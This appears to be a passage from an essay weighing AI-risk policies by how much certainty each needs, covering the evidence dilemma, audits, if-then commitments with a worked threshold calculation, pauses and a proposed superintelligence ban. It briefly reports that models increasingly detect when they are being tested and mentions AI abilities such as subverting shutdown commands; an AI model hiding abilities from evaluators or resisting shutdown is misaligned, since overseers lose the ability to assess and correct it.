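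The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI models change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report doesn't favor either course or recommend a particular policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) likewise says that governments will have to decide under uncertainty.

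The two sides of the dilemma match those of the formula for deciding whether to act now or wait. Entrenching a useless measure is a false alarm whose cost never ends, while waiting risks the harm that a late measure can no longer prevent. The dilemma is therefore worst for measures that are expensive and slow to prepare, and it almost disappears for those that are cheap and easy to cancel.

### How much certainty each proposal needs

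The proposals under discussion in late 2026 differ so much in cost that a single standard of proof for "controlling AI" makes little sense.

| Proposal | Cost if the danger is not real | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory talks between governments | Officials' time and perhaps some secrets | The danger is a serious possibility |
| Research and resilience | Modest, since much of the work is useful anyway | Very little about advanced AI |
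| Outside audits | Small for companies of this size | Auditors can find problems, and somebody will act on them |
| Commitments triggered by test results | Small, unless a test gives a false alarm | Tests will reveal the danger in time |
| A temporary pause | Large | The danger is likely or enormous, and rivals will stop too or are far behind |
| A permanent ban | Very large, if a safe system was possible | Nobody will find a safe way to build the banned systems, and governments can stop others from building them |

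Governments could hold exploratory talks about AI, like those Bohr proposed about the atomic bomb, without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. They would have to think the danger worth discussing and believe that talking would not reveal too much. An agreement to slow AI would require much more. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a campaign called Team Human has been demanding such an agreement since the autumn.

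On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

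Even a small chance of a serious accident would justify the accord's audits, if they work. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, written for Axios, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves". An audit that changes nothing has an s of zero, so no probability of an accident makes it worth even a small cost. The main doubt about the accord is therefore whether it will be effective, and more certainty about dangerous AI would not remove that doubt.

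A company or government can decide now what it will do if a model shows a particular ability in testing, and take on most of the burden only if that happens. The *International AI Safety Report* calls these "if-then" commitments, and says that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks from such abilities in 2025.

The invented pause shows how much a good test can help. If the danger is real, the pause saves $5 trillion and costs $2 trillion, a net gain of $3 trillion. If the danger is not real, it loses $2 trillion. Suppose that a test would reveal a real danger four times in five, early enough for the pause to work as well as before, and would give a false alarm one time in ten. A commitment to pause if the test is positive is worth making when

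p × 0.8 × $3 trillion > (1 − p) × 0.1 × $2 trillion

This holds when p is above about 8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for an unconditional pause. If the test detected a real danger only two times in five, the threshold would be about 14 per cent. If the test were equally likely to come out positive whether or not the danger was real, the threshold would stay at 40 per cent.

The value of these commitments depends on tests that are getting harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Testers also have no agreed threshold for loss of control, so a company could keep its commitment and still miss the danger.

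An unconditional pause sacrifices a great deal immediately, whether or not the danger is real. To justify one, its supporters need reason to think that the harm is either fairly likely or very large, and that a pause would avert much of it. A pause might do so if researchers used the time to solve the problem of control. If development simply moved to another country, a pause might avert almost none of the harm, even if the danger is real.

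The most far-reaching proposal is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes measures that require different amounts of certainty to justify. A new federal agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Development of advanced systems would stop until the agency was running and had set clear rules. Superintelligent systems would be permanently illegal, and people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent such systems everywhere.

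An agency that watches for dangerous AI abilities would be useful across a wide range of estimates of how likely those abilities are. The pause in Sen. Bernie Sanders's AI bill would have the drawbacks of any pause, and nobody can say in advance how long it would last. The bill faces long odds in Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

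Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible does little to weaken the case for the ban itself, because banning something nobody can build has almost no downside. Doubt about what such a system would do matters much more, because a permanent ban would also rule out one that was safe and extremely useful. The ban's downsides also depend on its wording. Cappelletti describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary also covers systems that match it across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, that might include systems not much more capable than those already on sale, and the downsides would then begin immediately.

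The closest precedent for a permanent ban on superintelligence is the 1949 advice of the General Advisory Committee's majority that the United States never build a hydrogen bomb. They could recommend this partly because they believed the country would lose little, since it already had atomic bombs. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence must similarly argue that less capable AI would provide most of the medicine, science and wealth that people hope to get from superintelligence.
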